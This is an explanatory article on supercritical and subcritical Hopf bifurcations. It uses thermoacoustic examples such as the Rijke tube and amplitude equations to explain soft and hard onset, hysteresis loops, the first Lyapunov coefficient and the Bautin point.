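# Supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations: soft onset, hard onset and hysteresis

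## What are soft and hard onset of an oscillation?

A Hopf bifurcation is the point at which a steady system starts to oscillate on its own as some outside condition changes. For example, the air in a pipe begins to hum, a bridge deck begins to twist in the wind, or two steady animal populations begin to rise and fall in turn. A bifurcation is any qualitative change in behaviour that occurs when a quantity passes a critical value. In a soft onset, or supercritical Hopf bifurcation, the oscillation begins at zero size and grows as the condition moves further past the threshold. If the condition is turned back, the oscillation shrinks to nothing along the same path. In a hard onset, or subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the oscillation jumps to a large size at the threshold, and turning the condition back a little does not stop it.

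### A pipe that hums

In 1859 the Dutch physicist Petrus Rijke used a burner to heat a piece of metal gauze inside a vertical pipe. Soon after he took the flame away, the pipe gave out a loud tone, which faded as the gauze cooled. *Rijke tube* (Manoj, Pawar and colleagues, 2022) traces the work that followed. Rijke found no sound with the pipe on its side, or with the gauze in the upper half, and correctly concluded that the tone needs a draught. Lord Rayleigh was the first to explain why the gauze had to be in the lower half.

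Air in an open pipe has a natural note, in which the pressure inside rises and falls while air moves in and out at the ends. That movement changes how much heat the air picks up from the gauze. Extra heat strengthens the note if it arrives while the air is compressed, because it makes the air push outward harder, and weakens the note if it arrives while the air is expanded. Friction and the escape of sound constantly drain energy from the note. This kind of energy loss, which makes a motion die away, is called damping. The pipe hums when the heat adds more energy over a cycle than damping removes.

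Laboratories now usually lay the pipe flat. In the version Matveev introduced in 2003, a blower drives air through the pipe and an electric current heats a wire mesh a quarter of the way along, so the experimenter can set the air flow and the heating separately. The heater power is then the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter changes slowly. Researchers usually write the control parameter as μ and measure it from the threshold, so μ = 0 at the threshold.

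At low power, air passes through the pipe steadily and the pressure does not fluctuate. This is an equilibrium, a state that does not change in time. The hum is a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation that is isolated, meaning that no oscillation of slightly different amplitude also repeats. In one horizontal tube that Manoj and colleagues describe, it was a loud tone of constant amplitude at 162.8 hertz. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but its swings are not isolated, because a slightly harder or softer first push produces a slightly larger or smaller swing that also repeats. The hum is a stable limit cycle because a slightly louder sound fades towards it and a slightly fainter one grows towards it.

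Limit cycles can also be unstable. Nearby motions then move away from the cycle, some inward and some outward, so nobody hears the cycle itself. The states from which the pipe settles into silence form the basin of attraction of silence, and those from which it settles into the hum form the basin of attraction of the hum. Where both outcomes are possible at the same heater power, an unstable limit cycle lies on the boundary between the two basins.

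This differs from resonance, in which a system responds to an outside force that already has a rhythm. Here the heater is steady and the rhythm comes from the air. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, illustrates the distinction with the Tacoma Narrows bridge, which collapsed in 1940 in a steady wind of 68 km/h and which many physics textbooks still present as a case of resonance. At that wind speed the deck would have shed eddies about once a second, but it twisted only about once every five seconds, so the eddies could not have been forcing it at their own rhythm. Instead, the deck's motion shaped the air flow, which in turn drove the motion.

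### Damping that changes sign

The threshold is easiest to see in a weight on a spring. If x is the distance from the rest position, m the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and c the damping, the motion obeys

m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0,

where x′ is the velocity and x″ the acceleration. With c above zero, the damping force opposes the velocity and the weight comes to rest. With c below zero, the force pushes in the direction in which the weight is already moving, so every swing is larger than the one before. Rest is still an equilibrium, since a weight with no displacement and no velocity stays where it is, but the smallest disturbance now grows.

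No ordinary spring has negative damping. It takes a source of power and some feedback, and often a delay. Jenkins finds the earliest mathematical treatment in an 1830 paper by the astronomer George Airy on the vocal cords. Airy supposed that part of the restoring force depends on where the cord was a short time τ ago:

x″(t) = −a x(t) − b x(t − τ).

For a short delay, the earlier position x(t − τ) is roughly x(t) − τ x′(t). Putting this into the equation gives x″ = −(a + b) x + bτ x′. The last term pushes in the direction of the velocity, so it acts as negative damping of strength bτ. A widely used model of the horizontal Rijke tube also has delayed feedback, because the heat the mesh releases depends on the air speed a moment earlier. Raising the heater power strengthens this feedback but leaves the ordinary losses unchanged. At low power the losses are larger than the negative damping from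 the feedback, so the net damping of small motions is positive. The two cancel at one particular power, called the Hopf point, and above it the net damping is negative.

Mathematicians state the same condition in terms of eigenvalues. Close to an equilibrium the rules of motion are nearly linear, meaning that twice the displacement gives twice the rates of change, and simple motions then follow the form e^(λt). The numbers λ for which this works are the eigenvalues. For the spring they solve mλ² + cλ + k = 0, and when the damping is weak the solutions are a pair of complex numbers,

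λ = −c/2m ± iω.

The real part, −c/2m, is the rate at which the motion grows or decays, and the imaginary part, ω, sets how fast it oscillates. Manoj and colleagues plot an example with m = 1, k = 10 and c = 0.2, for which λ is −0.1 ± 3.16i. The weight completes a swing about every two units of time, and each swing is 18 percent smaller than the last. If c is −0.2 instead, the eigenvalues are +0.1 ± 3.16i. The period is the same, but each swing is 22 percent larger than the last.

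With the real part plotted horizontally and the imaginary part vertically, the two eigenvalues are mirror images in the horizontal axis. As the damping falls, both move to the right, and the Hopf point is where they cross the vertical axis, where the real part is zero. A single real eigenvalue crossing at zero would also make rest unstable, but the system would then move away from rest without oscillating. A real tube has many possible notes and so many pairs of eigenvalues. The theorem requires that only one pair be on the axis at the threshold, and that it cross at a nonzero speed. The height of the crossing, ω, also gives the pitch, because an oscillation of small amplitude near the Hopf point has a period close to 2π/ω.

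Jenkins objects that this picture makes the two sides of the threshold look equivalent. Any friction produces positive damping, but negative damping requires an energy source and a mechanism to time the energy's delivery, neither of which is apparent from the sign of a parameter.

Eigenvalues also don't determine whether the onset is soft or hard, because they come from the linear part of the equations. The linear part predicts that a growing oscillation will grow for ever, but in reality the motion becomes large enough for nonlinear effects to matter, and these determine where it ends up. A purely linear system exactly at the threshold, μ = 0, can oscillate at any amplitude, so it has a whole family of oscillations. Kuznetsov's *One-Parameter Bifurcations of Equilibria*, a textbook chapter, uses this family to make the birth of limit cycles plausible. Nonlinear terms bend the family away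 from μ = 0, so that each small amplitude occurs at its own value of the control parameter μ. The onset is soft if the family bends towards the side where rest is unstable, and hard if it bends towards the side where rest is still stable.

### The two diagrams

The standard graph of this has the control parameter on the horizontal axis and the settled amplitude on the vertical axis. For the tube, the amplitude is an average size of the pressure fluctuation. Solid lines show stable states and dashed lines show unstable ones.

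In the diagram for soft onset, a solid line along the bottom axis represents the silent tube up to the Hopf point. To the right of that point the line is dashed, because silence is still an equilibrium there but an unstable one. A solid curve leaves the axis steeply at the Hopf point and then flattens, like the upper half of a parabola lying on its side, because the amplitude grows as the square root of μ. As the power rises, the amplitude follows the axis to the Hopf point and then the curve. As the power falls, it retraces the same path. Manoj and colleagues show measurements from a horizontal tube with a low air flow in which the amplitudes are nearly the same on the way up and on the way down.

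The hard-onset diagram has the same line along the axis, solid up to the Hopf point and dashed beyond it. But the curve that starts at the Hopf point is dashed and runs up and to the left, over the part of the axis where silence is stable. This dashed curve is the unstable limit cycle. At a lower power, the curve turns at the fold point, becomes solid, and runs back to the right, passing high above the Hopf point. The solid part is the large stable limit cycle. The two limit cycles meet at the fold point and both vanish there.

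*Effect of Colored Noise on Coupled Thermoacoustic Oscillators* (2026) gives numbers for a model tube, with heater power in dimensionless units. The Hopf point lies at 0.62 and the fold point at 0.52. As the power rises from zero, the tube stays silent up to 0.62, where the amplitude jumps to the upper curve. When the power is lowered again, the tube keeps humming until 0.52, about 16 percent below the power at which the hum began. Between 0.52 and 0.62 the tube is bistable. At 0.57, for example, it may be silent or loud depending on whether the power rose or fell to that value, and this dependence on direction is called hysteresis.

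The height of the dashed curve also shows roughly how large a disturbance the silent tube can absorb. At 0.57, a disturbance smaller than this dies out and a larger one grows into the full hum. Between 0.57 and 0.62, the curve falls to the axis and the silent state's basin of attraction shrinks to nothing. So even before the silent tube becomes unstable, a small disturbance can set it humming. Arnol'd (1983) notes that a smooth fluid flow can likewise turn turbulent without ever losing its stability, if its basin of attraction shrinks as the flow speeds up.

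The upper solid curve does not follow from the Hopf bifurcation. The theory describes only the neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where it establishes the small unstable cycle. Whether a large stable oscillation exists farther from the equilibrium, and how far below the threshold it persists, depends on the rest of the system. Kuznetsov therefore says only that returning the parameter to a value below the threshold after a hard onset "may not" restore the equilibrium, since the system may have left the equilibrium's basin of attraction.

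Both diagrams show settled amplitudes, so measuring each point requires the experimenter to hold the parameter fixed and wait. If the parameter keeps changing, even a soft onset can look abrupt. Kuznetsov considers a system with soft onset whose parameter increases slowly and continuously. The system stays very close to rest for some time after the Hopf point, then starts to oscillate with an amplitude that is already fairly large. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) also notes that in laminar thermoacoustic systems, the transition can occur at a different parameter value from the Hopf point when the parameter changes steadily. A sudden jump in a recording is therefore weak evidence of hard onset unless we also know how fast the parameter was changing.

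### Where the names come from

In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, the small limit cycle exists beyond the critical parameter value; in a subcritical one, it exists before that value. Kuznetsov calls the terms somewhat misleading, because "before" and "after" depend on which way the parameter is varied. Golubitsky and Rabinowitz, in *Commentary*, follow the usual convention of starting from the side on which the equilibrium is stable. If the equilibrium is stable against every other kind of small motion, a supercritical cycle is then always stable and surrounds an unstable equilibrium, while a subcritical cycle is unstable and surrounds a stable equilibrium. The sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient determines which type a given set of equations has.

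A soft onset can ruin a machine if the amplitude grows large enough, and the large oscillation after a hard onset may be harmless, so the names do not indicate severity. The subcritical bifurcation is the one with the jump, although a newcomer might take its name to mean the milder of the two. The word "instability" can also mislead. Propulsion engineers use "thermoacoustic instability" for violent pressure oscillations like those NASA met in the 1960s while testing the F-1 engine of the Saturn V rocket. Mathematically, such an oscillation is a stable limit cycle, and its stability is part of what makes it so destructive.

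"Soft" and "hard" describe what an observer sees. Arnol'd uses the terms for two routes from smooth to turbulent flow. The soft route is a chain of soft losses of stability, while in the hard route the new motion develops far from the old one. Kuznetsov calls the same two types "soft or noncatastrophic" and "sharp or catastrophic".

The mathematics predates Hopf. Henri Poincaré introduced the idea of following an equilibrium as a changing parameter makes it unstable. In the 1930s the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Andronov, who coined the term "self-oscillation", worked out the case of two variables with several collaborators, including which limit cycles are stable. Eberhard Hopf extended the result to any finite number of variables in a paper from a session of the Saxon Academy of Sciences in Leipzig on 19 January 1942. Hopf doubted that the main theorem held "anything new" and said the techniques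 went back to Poincaré some fifty years earlier. Asked long afterwards what had prompted the work, Hopf could not remember. Golubitsky and Rabinowitz guess that it was fluid mechanics, since the paper mentions the regular shedding of eddies behind an obstacle in a fast enough stream.

Hopf's original paper was hard to obtain, and Marsden and McCracken included an English version by Howard and Kopell (1976), *A Translation of Hopf's Original Paper*, in their book on the subject. Many authors now write "Andronov–Hopf bifurcation", and some put Poincaré's name first.

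## Why does one type grow smoothly while the other jumps?

In a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, nonlinear effects add damping as the oscillation grows, so it settles while it is still small. In a subcritical one, they remove damping, so the oscillation grows faster as it gets larger, until another effect limits it at a much larger amplitude.

Near the Hopf point the state of the system circles the equilibrium, so two numbers describe it: the distance r from the equilibrium, which is the amplitude, and the angle θ around it. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, writes the soft case as

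r′ = μr − r³

θ′ = ω + br²

Here ω is the frequency of a very small oscillation, and b sets how much the frequency shifts as the amplitude grows. The angle does not appear in the first equation, so we can solve for the amplitude on its own. We scale r and time to keep the numbers simple.

The amplitude equation has no r² term because quadratic effects push the state outward during one part of each turn and inward during another, and these pushes cancel at that order. Kuznetsov proves in *Elements of Applied Bifurcation Theory* that a smooth change of coordinates removes the quadratic terms. Their remaining influence appears in the coefficient of r³, whose sign determines whether the bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical.

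### Soft onset

Dividing the amplitude equation by r gives the growth rate, which is the fraction by which the amplitude changes per unit of time:

r′/r = μ − r².

The growth rate of a tiny oscillation is μ. It falls as the amplitude r increases and reaches zero at r = √μ. Smaller oscillations grow towards this amplitude and larger ones shrink towards it, so the limit cycle is stable.

At μ = 0.01 the settled amplitude is 0.1, and at μ = 0.04 it is 0.2, so going four times as far past the Hopf point doubles the amplitude. The amplitude rises steeply at first, by 0.1 between μ = 0 and μ = 0.01 but by only 0.04 over the next 0.01. It still increases continuously from zero, and even a settled amplitude of 0.001 occurs, at μ = 0.000001.

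If the experimenter now turns μ back from 0.04 to 0.01, the oscillation initially has an amplitude of 0.2 and a growth rate of 0.01 − 0.2² = −0.03. It shrinks until its amplitude reaches 0.1, the same as on the way up. At μ = 0 and below, the growth rate is negative at every amplitude, so the oscillation dies out. Each value of μ has only one stable state, so the settled amplitude cannot depend on the direction of the sweep.

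Settling can take a long time, though. At μ = 0 the equation is r′ = −r³, and an oscillation of amplitude 0.1 takes 150 time units to halve and 4,950 to fall to 0.01. At μ = −0.1 it halves in less than 7 time units. Rothman calls the slow decay critical slowing down.

### Hard onset

With the opposite sign on the cubic term, the equation becomes

r′ = μr + r³,

and the growth rate is μ + r². When μ is negative, this is zero at r = √(−μ), but the limit cycle there is unstable. A smaller oscillation has a negative growth rate and dies out, while a larger one has a positive growth rate and gets larger still. The cycle has radius 0.2 at μ = −0.04 and 0.1 at μ = −0.01, and it shrinks onto the equilibrium at μ = 0.

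Above the Hopf point, this equation has no limit cycle. At μ = 0.01, an oscillation that starts at amplitude 0.001 becomes infinite after about 460 time units. No physical system does this; the equation holds only for small r.

To give the system somewhere to land, the usual textbook example adds one more term:

r′ = μr + r³ − r⁵.

The growth rate is now μ + r² − r⁴. The cubic term amplifies the oscillation at moderate amplitudes, and the fifth-order term damps it at large ones. Their combined contribution, r² − r⁴, reaches its maximum of 1/4 at r² = 1/2, or r ≈ 0.71. An oscillation of the right size can therefore persist even when small motions are damped, as long as μ is at least −1/4.

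Setting the growth rate to zero gives a quadratic equation in r², with the solutions

r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ))/2.

The plus sign gives a large, stable limit cycle for every μ above −1/4, and the minus sign gives the unstable one, which exists only for μ between −1/4 and 0. The fold point is therefore at μ = −1/4 and the Hopf point at μ = 0, and the system is bistable between them.

| μ | Soft onset: settled amplitude | Hard onset: unstable cycle | Hard onset: large stable cycle |
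|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | none | none |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 (the two cycles merge) |
| −0.10 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | shrinks to 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | none | 1.02 |

### Once round the loop

Suppose the system with hard onset is at rest at μ = −0.3 and the experimenter raises μ slowly, waiting at each value. The two limit cycles appear at μ = −0.25, but the system stays at rest up to μ = 0 because rest is still stable. Just above 0, the smallest disturbance grows until the system reaches the nearest stable state, the large cycle with r ≈ 1. Raising μ further to 0.04 increases the amplitude only to 1.02.

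When the experimenter lowers μ again, the amplitude is still 1 at the Hopf point, where the oscillation began. It falls to 0.94 at μ = −0.1, 0.85 at −0.2 and about 0.71 at −0.25, where the stable cycle meets the unstable one. Kartofelev (2024), in *Classification of bifurcations in 2-D systems*, describes the merged cycle as half-stable because it attracts motions from outside but repels those inside. Any further decrease in μ removes the cycle, and the system collapses to rest. Raising μ back to −0.1 does not restart the oscillation, which returns only if μ passes 0 again or the system receives a strong enough disturbance.

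The radius of the unstable cycle determines how strong a disturbance must be to start the oscillation. At μ = −0.1 this radius is 0.336, so a kick that moves the resting system to r = 0.33 dies out, while one that moves it to r = 0.34 grows into the full oscillation at r = 0.94. The smallest kick that works is therefore about 36 percent of the size of the full oscillation. At μ = −0.01, a kick of just over 0.10 is enough. Lanza, Ponta and colleagues (2010), in *Complex dynamics in hard oscillators*, use the older name "hard excitation" for a system that needs a strong disturbance before it oscillates.

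In this equation the unstable cycle is a circle, so only the size of the kick matters. In most real systems the cycle is distorted, and the size needed also depends on the kick's direction and timing.

A simulation can trace the same loop by stepping the parameter up and then down. *Networks of coupled circuits* (2014) describes such a sweep, with one jump at the subcritical Hopf point and the other at the fold point. Running the equations backwards in time can reveal the unstable cycle by making it attracting, but this failed in that model for numerical reasons.

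The fold point is at μ = −1/4 only because all the coefficients are 1. With a cubic coefficient β, the equation is r′ = μr + βr³ − r⁵, the fold point is at μ = −β²/4, and the jump at the Hopf point reaches r = √β. *Hysteresis bifurcation and application to delayed Fitzhugh-Nagumo neural systems* (Chen and Campbell, 2020) gives the general formula and uses it for a model nerve cell. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, the bistable range is 100 times narrower, but the jump is only about three times smaller. A system can therefore jump noticeably even when its hysteresis is too narrow to measure.

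The numbers also depend on which powers of r the equation contains. Lanza and colleagues use r² and r³ where the textbook equation has r³ and r⁵. With coefficients of 1 and −1, their fold point is also at −1/4, but at a parameter value of −0.1, the smallest kick that triggers the jump is 0.11 instead of 0.34. Simple equations like these show what kind of hysteresis loop to expect, but predicting how large a kick a particular machine can withstand requires that machine's own nonlinear terms.

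### A jump in the parameter and a jump in time

In this loop, the settled amplitude jumps from 0 just below the Hopf point to 1 just above it, but the system does not necessarily move quickly from one to the other.

When μ = 0.01, a small leftover motion of amplitude 0.001 grows at a rate of about 0.01 at first. The time needed to get from one amplitude to another is the integral of dr/(μr + r³ − r⁵) between them, which is about 426 time units from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.1 the cubic term is as strong as the linear one, and the growth speeds up. The oscillation then needs only 36 more units to come within 10 percent of its final amplitude of 1.005, and 38 to come within 1 percent. If ω is 1, one turn takes 6.3 units, so the system makes about 68 turns during the slow growth and then grows tenfold in about six.

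The soft system at the same μ starts almost exactly as the hard one does. Both take about 230 units to grow from 0.001 to 0.01, because the nonlinear terms hardly matter at those amplitudes. Later, the soft oscillation needs about 300 units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final amplitude, while the hard one needs about 36. So we can't tell the type from the beginning of a recording, although we may be able to tell from the final rise.

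The wait is longer closer to the Hopf point. At μ = 0.001, the hard system needs about 3,450 time units to grow from 0.001 to full size. An experimenter who waits only 1,000 time units will record no oscillation and place the Hopf point at too high a value of μ.

The collapse at the other end of the loop can be slow too. Just below the fold point no limit cycle exists, but the amplitude r falls very slowly as it passes 0.71. Kartofelev calls this slow region a "ghost" of the vanished cycles. The amplitude takes about 16 time units to fall from 1 to 0.1 at μ = −0.3, 35 at −0.26 and 104 at −0.251. An oscillation that is still running soon after the parameter changes may therefore already be decaying.

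The amplitude equation also shows how far past the Hopf point a continuous sweep can delay a soft onset. Suppose μ rises at a steady rate from −0.1 in a soft system with a small initial motion. The motion decays until μ reaches 0, then grows, returning to its initial size at μ = +0.1, where the settled amplitude is already 0.32. After that, the motion grows steeply. On a slow downward sweep the amplitude follows √μ almost to zero, so the upward and downward curves enclose a loop even though the system never has two stable states at the same μ. In a real system, noise keeps restarting the motion and shortens the delay.

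Chen and Campbell list three usual signs of hysteresis: the output lags behind the input, the path forms a loop, and the result does not depend on how fast the input changes. They attribute all three to having several stable states at once, together with motion that is fast compared with the change in the parameter. A continuous sweep through a soft onset produces the lag and the loop without coexisting stable states.

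Large steps in the parameter can also produce an apparent jump. In *Canard explosions in turbulent thermo-fluid systems*, Bhavi, Sudarsanan and colleagues (2024) raised the air flow through a gas burner in steps of 30 litres per minute, and the pressure fluctuations jumped from 420 to 3,525 pascals between two neighbouring settings. When they repeated that stretch in steps of 10 litres per minute, they found intermediate states in which bursts of loud oscillation interrupted quieter periods. When they lowered the air flow again, the amplitude retraced its path. A continuous but extremely steep transition like this is called a canard explosion. Because a steep rise can occur without hysteresis, the return path needs to be measured as well.

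### A subcritical point without a loop

The hysteresis loop in the worked example closes only because the −r⁵ term provides a stable outer cycle. If the fifth-order term were +r⁵, the small unstable cycle would look almost the same near the Hopf point, but beyond it the amplitude would grow without limit. According to Kartofelev, a system that leaves the equilibrium may go to another equilibrium, another limit cycle, infinity, or, with three or more variables, a chaotic state. If it goes to another equilibrium, the Hopf point does not lead to a lasting oscillation.

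A stable outer state also does not guarantee that the jump can be reversed. Chen and Campbell call a jump reversible if changing the parameter can return the system to its original state. Reversal requires the outer state to disappear or lose stability within the parameter's available range. In the worked example this happens at μ = −0.25, so an engineer who could lower μ only to −0.2 could not stop the oscillation that way.

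### A loop after a soft onset

Hysteresis can also occur in a system whose Hopf bifurcation is supercritical. Consider

r′ = μr − 0.24r³ + 0.9r⁵ − r⁷.

The cubic term is negative, so the onset is soft. As μ rises from 0, the amplitude grows smoothly to 0.45 at μ = 0.020. There the small stable cycle meets an unstable one and vanishes, and the amplitude jumps to 0.71. As μ falls again, the large oscillation lasts until μ = 0.016, where its amplitude is 0.63. The amplitude then drops to 0.32 and shrinks smoothly to zero at μ = 0. Both branches of this hysteresis loop are oscillations, and there is a fold of limit cycles at each end. Chen and Campbell also describe this arrangement.

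Experimenters have seen such jumps in burners. *A reduced-order mean-field synchronization model for thermoacoustic systems* (2025) credits Ananthkrishnan and colleagues with proposing from theory that a small oscillation could jump to a large one, before others observed this in several systems. *Mean-field synchronization model of turbulent thermoacoustic transitions* (2022) describes a case in which a 201-hertz pressure oscillation jumps from about 1.5 to 5.6 kilopascals. Manoj and colleagues note that the pitch need not change. A listener may therefore notice only that the tone has become much louder.

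Kancharlapalli, Thonti and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphosis of transition between states of limit cycle oscillations in aeroacoustic system*, measured hysteresis between two oscillations in a duct with no flame. They blew air through two perforated plates and raised the flow. With the plates 16 millimetres apart, a loud tone near 440 hertz changed abruptly to a quieter one near 470 hertz, and the change back occurred at a different flow. With the plates 18 millimetres apart, the loudness fell steeply but followed the same path back when the flow was lowered. In both cases the duct was already sounding before the drop, so the hysteresis at 16 millimetres does not show how the sound first began.

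Finding that rest and a large oscillation are both stable at the same parameter value does not show that the Hopf bifurcation is subcritical. If the coefficient 0.24 in the last equation is changed to 0.15, the onset is still soft, and the amplitude grows smoothly to 0.32 at μ = 0.007 before it jumps to 0.84. But as μ decreases, the large oscillation now persists past the Hopf point to μ = −0.025, then collapses directly to rest. Between −0.025 and 0, rest and the large oscillation are both stable, as in the subcritical case.

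To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to look for a small stable oscillation just above the Hopf point and turn the parameter back before that oscillation jumps. Kartofelev suggests a similar quick test on a computer, in which the bifurcation is supercritical if a small attracting cycle appears as soon as the equilibrium becomes unstable and shrinks to zero when the parameter is turned back. In the last example, the small oscillation exists over a range of μ only 0.007 wide, so a sweep in steps of 0.01 would miss it and show a jump from rest to 0.84, followed by a wide loop on the way back.

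## What decides which type a system has?

The nonlinear terms determine whether a Hopf bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical. The eigenvalues give the Hopf point and the oscillation frequency there, but two systems with identical eigenvalues can have opposite types.

### An energy balance

Consider a weight on a spring whose damping depends on its position:

x″ + x = (μ + ax² − bx⁴)x′, with b above zero.

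The bracket acts as negative damping when it is positive and as ordinary damping when it is negative. For very small x it is approximately μ, so the Hopf point is at μ = 0 for any a and b.

If the bracket is small, the motion over one cycle is close to x = A cos t, where A is the amplitude, and the energy is A²/2. The force supplies power equal to force times velocity, which is (μ + ax² − bx⁴)x′². Over a full cycle x′² averages A²/2, x²x′² averages A⁴/8 and x⁴x′² averages A⁶/16. The energy A²/2 changes at the rate AA′, so setting this equal to the average power and dividing by A gives

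A′ = (A/2)(μ + aA²/4 − bA⁴/8).

This is the amplitude equation from the previous section, derived here from a mechanical system. The onset is soft when a is negative, because moderate motion is then damped more than small motion, and hard when a is positive, because moderate motion is then damped less.

Suppose a and b are both 0.1 and μ is −0.01, so the rest state is stable. The bracket in the amplitude equation is −0.0045 at A = 0.5, so an oscillation of that amplitude dies out. At A = 1 the bracket is +0.0025 and the oscillation grows. At A = 1.3 it is −0.0035 and the oscillation shrinks towards a stable cycle with an amplitude of about 1.2. If a is −0.1 instead, oscillations of every size die out at this μ and the onset is soft, but the Hopf point is still at μ = 0.

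If we stiffen the spring by adding a cubic term to the restoring force, the spring stores extra energy as the weight moves out and returns it as the weight moves back in. The added force does no net work over a cycle, so to this order it changes the frequency of the oscillation but not the type of bifurcation.

### The first Lyapunov coefficient

Most systems have more than one relevant variable and have quadratic terms as well as cubic ones, which makes the energy balance harder to do by eye. The first Lyapunov coefficient, l₁, does the same accounting for any smooth system. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation*, adapted from an article by Kuznetsov, starts by expanding the equations at the Hopf point. With x now standing for the whole list of variables, measured from equilibrium,

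x′ = Ax + ½B(x, x) + ⅙C(x, x, x) + …

Here A is the matrix of linear rates, B contains all the second derivatives and C all the third derivatives. If the critical eigenvalues are ±iω₀, the coefficient is

l₁ = (1/2ω₀) Re[⟨p, C(q, q, q̄)⟩ − 2⟨p, B(q, A⁻¹B(q, q̄))⟩ + ⟨p, B(q̄, (2iω₀I − A)⁻¹B(q, q))⟩].

The vector q satisfies Aq = iω₀q. Its complex entries give how strongly each variable takes part in the oscillation and how far it lags behind the others. The vector q̄ is the complex conjugate of q, and I is the identity matrix. The vector p satisfies Aᵀp = −iω₀p, where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, and we scale p so that ⟨p, q⟩ = 1. The bracket ⟨p, u⟩ means the sum of p̄ⱼuⱼ over all the variables. It gives the part of a push u that acts on the oscillation and leaves out the part that only disturbs the damped variables. Taking the real part, Re, keeps the effect on the amplitude and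 drops the effect on the frequency.

The term with C is the direct effect of the cubic terms. The two terms with B come from the quadratic terms, whose direct effect on the amplitude cancels over a turn, as the previous section explained. They still act indirectly, because the square of an oscillation has a steady part and a part at twice the frequency:

(r cos θ)² = r²/2 + (r²/2) cos 2θ.

The steady part, B(q, q̄), shifts the point about which the system oscillates, and A⁻¹ determines how far. The double-frequency part, B(q, q), adds a ripple that distorts the cycle, and (2iω₀I − A)⁻¹ determines its size. The outer B in each term gives the effect of the shift or ripple on the original oscillation. Both effects grow as r³, so they can matter as much as the cubic terms.

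Onset is soft when l₁ is negative and hard when l₁ is positive. The scaling of q affects the size of l₁ but not its sign. For example, doubling q multiplies l₁ by four.

The inverse matrices also account for variables that do not oscillate on their own. Suppose the amplitude obeys r′ = μr + rz − r³, and a third variable z obeys z′ = −z + 2r². For example, z might be a temperature that rises as the motion heats the system and that weakens the damping. Near the Hopf point, z settles close to 2r², so the amplitude equation becomes approximately r′ = μr + r³ and the onset is hard. Ignoring z because it decays to zero at rest would leave only the −r³ term, which wrongly implies soft onset. Kuznetsov warns of this mistake with an example in which a linear approximation for the damped variables gives the wrong stability.

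### When quadratic terms decide

With only two variables the calculation reduces to partial derivatives. Lanza and colleagues quote the standard formula from a textbook by Guckenheimer and Holmes. It applies once we have chosen coordinates in which the linear part is a pure rotation,

x′ = −ωy + F(x, y)

y′ = ωx + G(x, y),

where F and G contain only nonlinear terms. Let β be the coefficient of r³ in the amplitude equation, as in the previous section. Then

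16β = F_xxx + F_xyy + G_xxy + G_yyy + (1/ω)[F_xy(F_xx + F_yy) − G_xy(G_xx + G_yy) − F_xxG_xx + F_yyG_yy].

The subscripts denote partial derivatives at the equilibrium, so F_xx is the second derivative of F with respect to x. β and l₁ have the same sign.

Consider the system

x′ = μx − y + x² − x³

y′ = x + μy + sx²,

where s is a number we can choose. At μ = 0 we have ω = 1, F = x² − x³ and G = sx². The only nonzero derivatives are F_xxx = −6, F_xx = 2 and G_xx = 2s, so

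16β = −6 − 4s.

The onset is soft when s = 0 (β = −0.375) and hard when s = −2 (β = +0.125), even though the only cubic term, −x³, damps the motion in both cases. The eigenvalues are μ ± i for every s, so linear analysis cannot distinguish the two systems.

The general formula shows where the difference comes from. Its three terms contribute as follows:

| Contribution to 16β | General s | s = 0 | s = −2 |
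|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic term | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Shift of the centre | −8s | 0 | +16 |
| Ripple at twice the frequency | +4s | 0 | −8 |
| Total | −6 − 4s | −6 | +2 |

With s = −2, an oscillation of radius r moves its centre to the right by r², so at r = 0.1 the centre lies at x = 0.01. There the x² term in the first equation amplifies small displacements, since its slope is 2x. A larger oscillation moves its centre farther right, where the amplification is stronger. The cubic damping and the ripple offset most, but not all, of this amplification. At μ = −0.001, a disturbance of radius much above 0.09 therefore grows, even though the rest state is stable.

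Each Hopf point has its own type, and the same equations can have several Hopf points. In *Bifurcation Control*, Chen, Moiola and Wang (2000) describe a model of a small electric power network whose control parameter is the demand for reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between the generator and the load. The model has a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at a demand of 10.946 and a supercritical one at 11.407.

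### The Bautin point

If a second adjustable quantity, such as s in the last example, changes β, the type switches where β passes through zero. The point where μ and β are both zero is called the Bautin point, and in the example it lies at s = −1.5. Reaching it requires adjusting two quantities, so an experimenter who changes only one will normally miss it.

At the Bautin point the cubic term vanishes and the fifth-order term determines what happens. In the equation from the previous section,

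r′ = μr + βr³ − r⁵,

setting β to zero gives a settled amplitude of μ^(1/4). This is still a soft onset, since the amplitude starts from zero, but it is much steeper than the usual square root. For positive β, the bistable range of β²/4 and the jump of √β both shrink to nothing as β falls to zero, so a hard onset fades continuously into a soft one:

| β | Width of bistable range | Jump at the Hopf point | Settled amplitude at μ = 0.0001 |
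|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0 | none | none | 0.10 |
| −0.01 | none | none | 0.08 |
| −1 | none | none | 0.01 |

The systems in the rows for 0.01 and −0.01 are of opposite types, but their amplitudes are nearly the same just past the Hopf point. An experimenter with ordinary noise and step sizes could not distinguish them. Someone who calculates a β close to zero from measured coefficients should not put much weight on its sign.

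On a map with μ on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis, the Hopf points form the line μ = 0. The fold points form the curve μ = −β²/4 for β > 0, which ends where it touches the Hopf line, at the Bautin point. Because the curve ends, a system can go round its end. For example, a system could start at rest at μ = −0.1 and β = 1, inside the bistable range. If β is lowered to −1, μ is raised to 0.1, and β is then raised back to 1, the oscillation begins softly and reaches an amplitude of 1.04 without a jump. If μ then returns to −0.1, both parameters are back at their starting values, but the system oscillates with amplitude 0.94.

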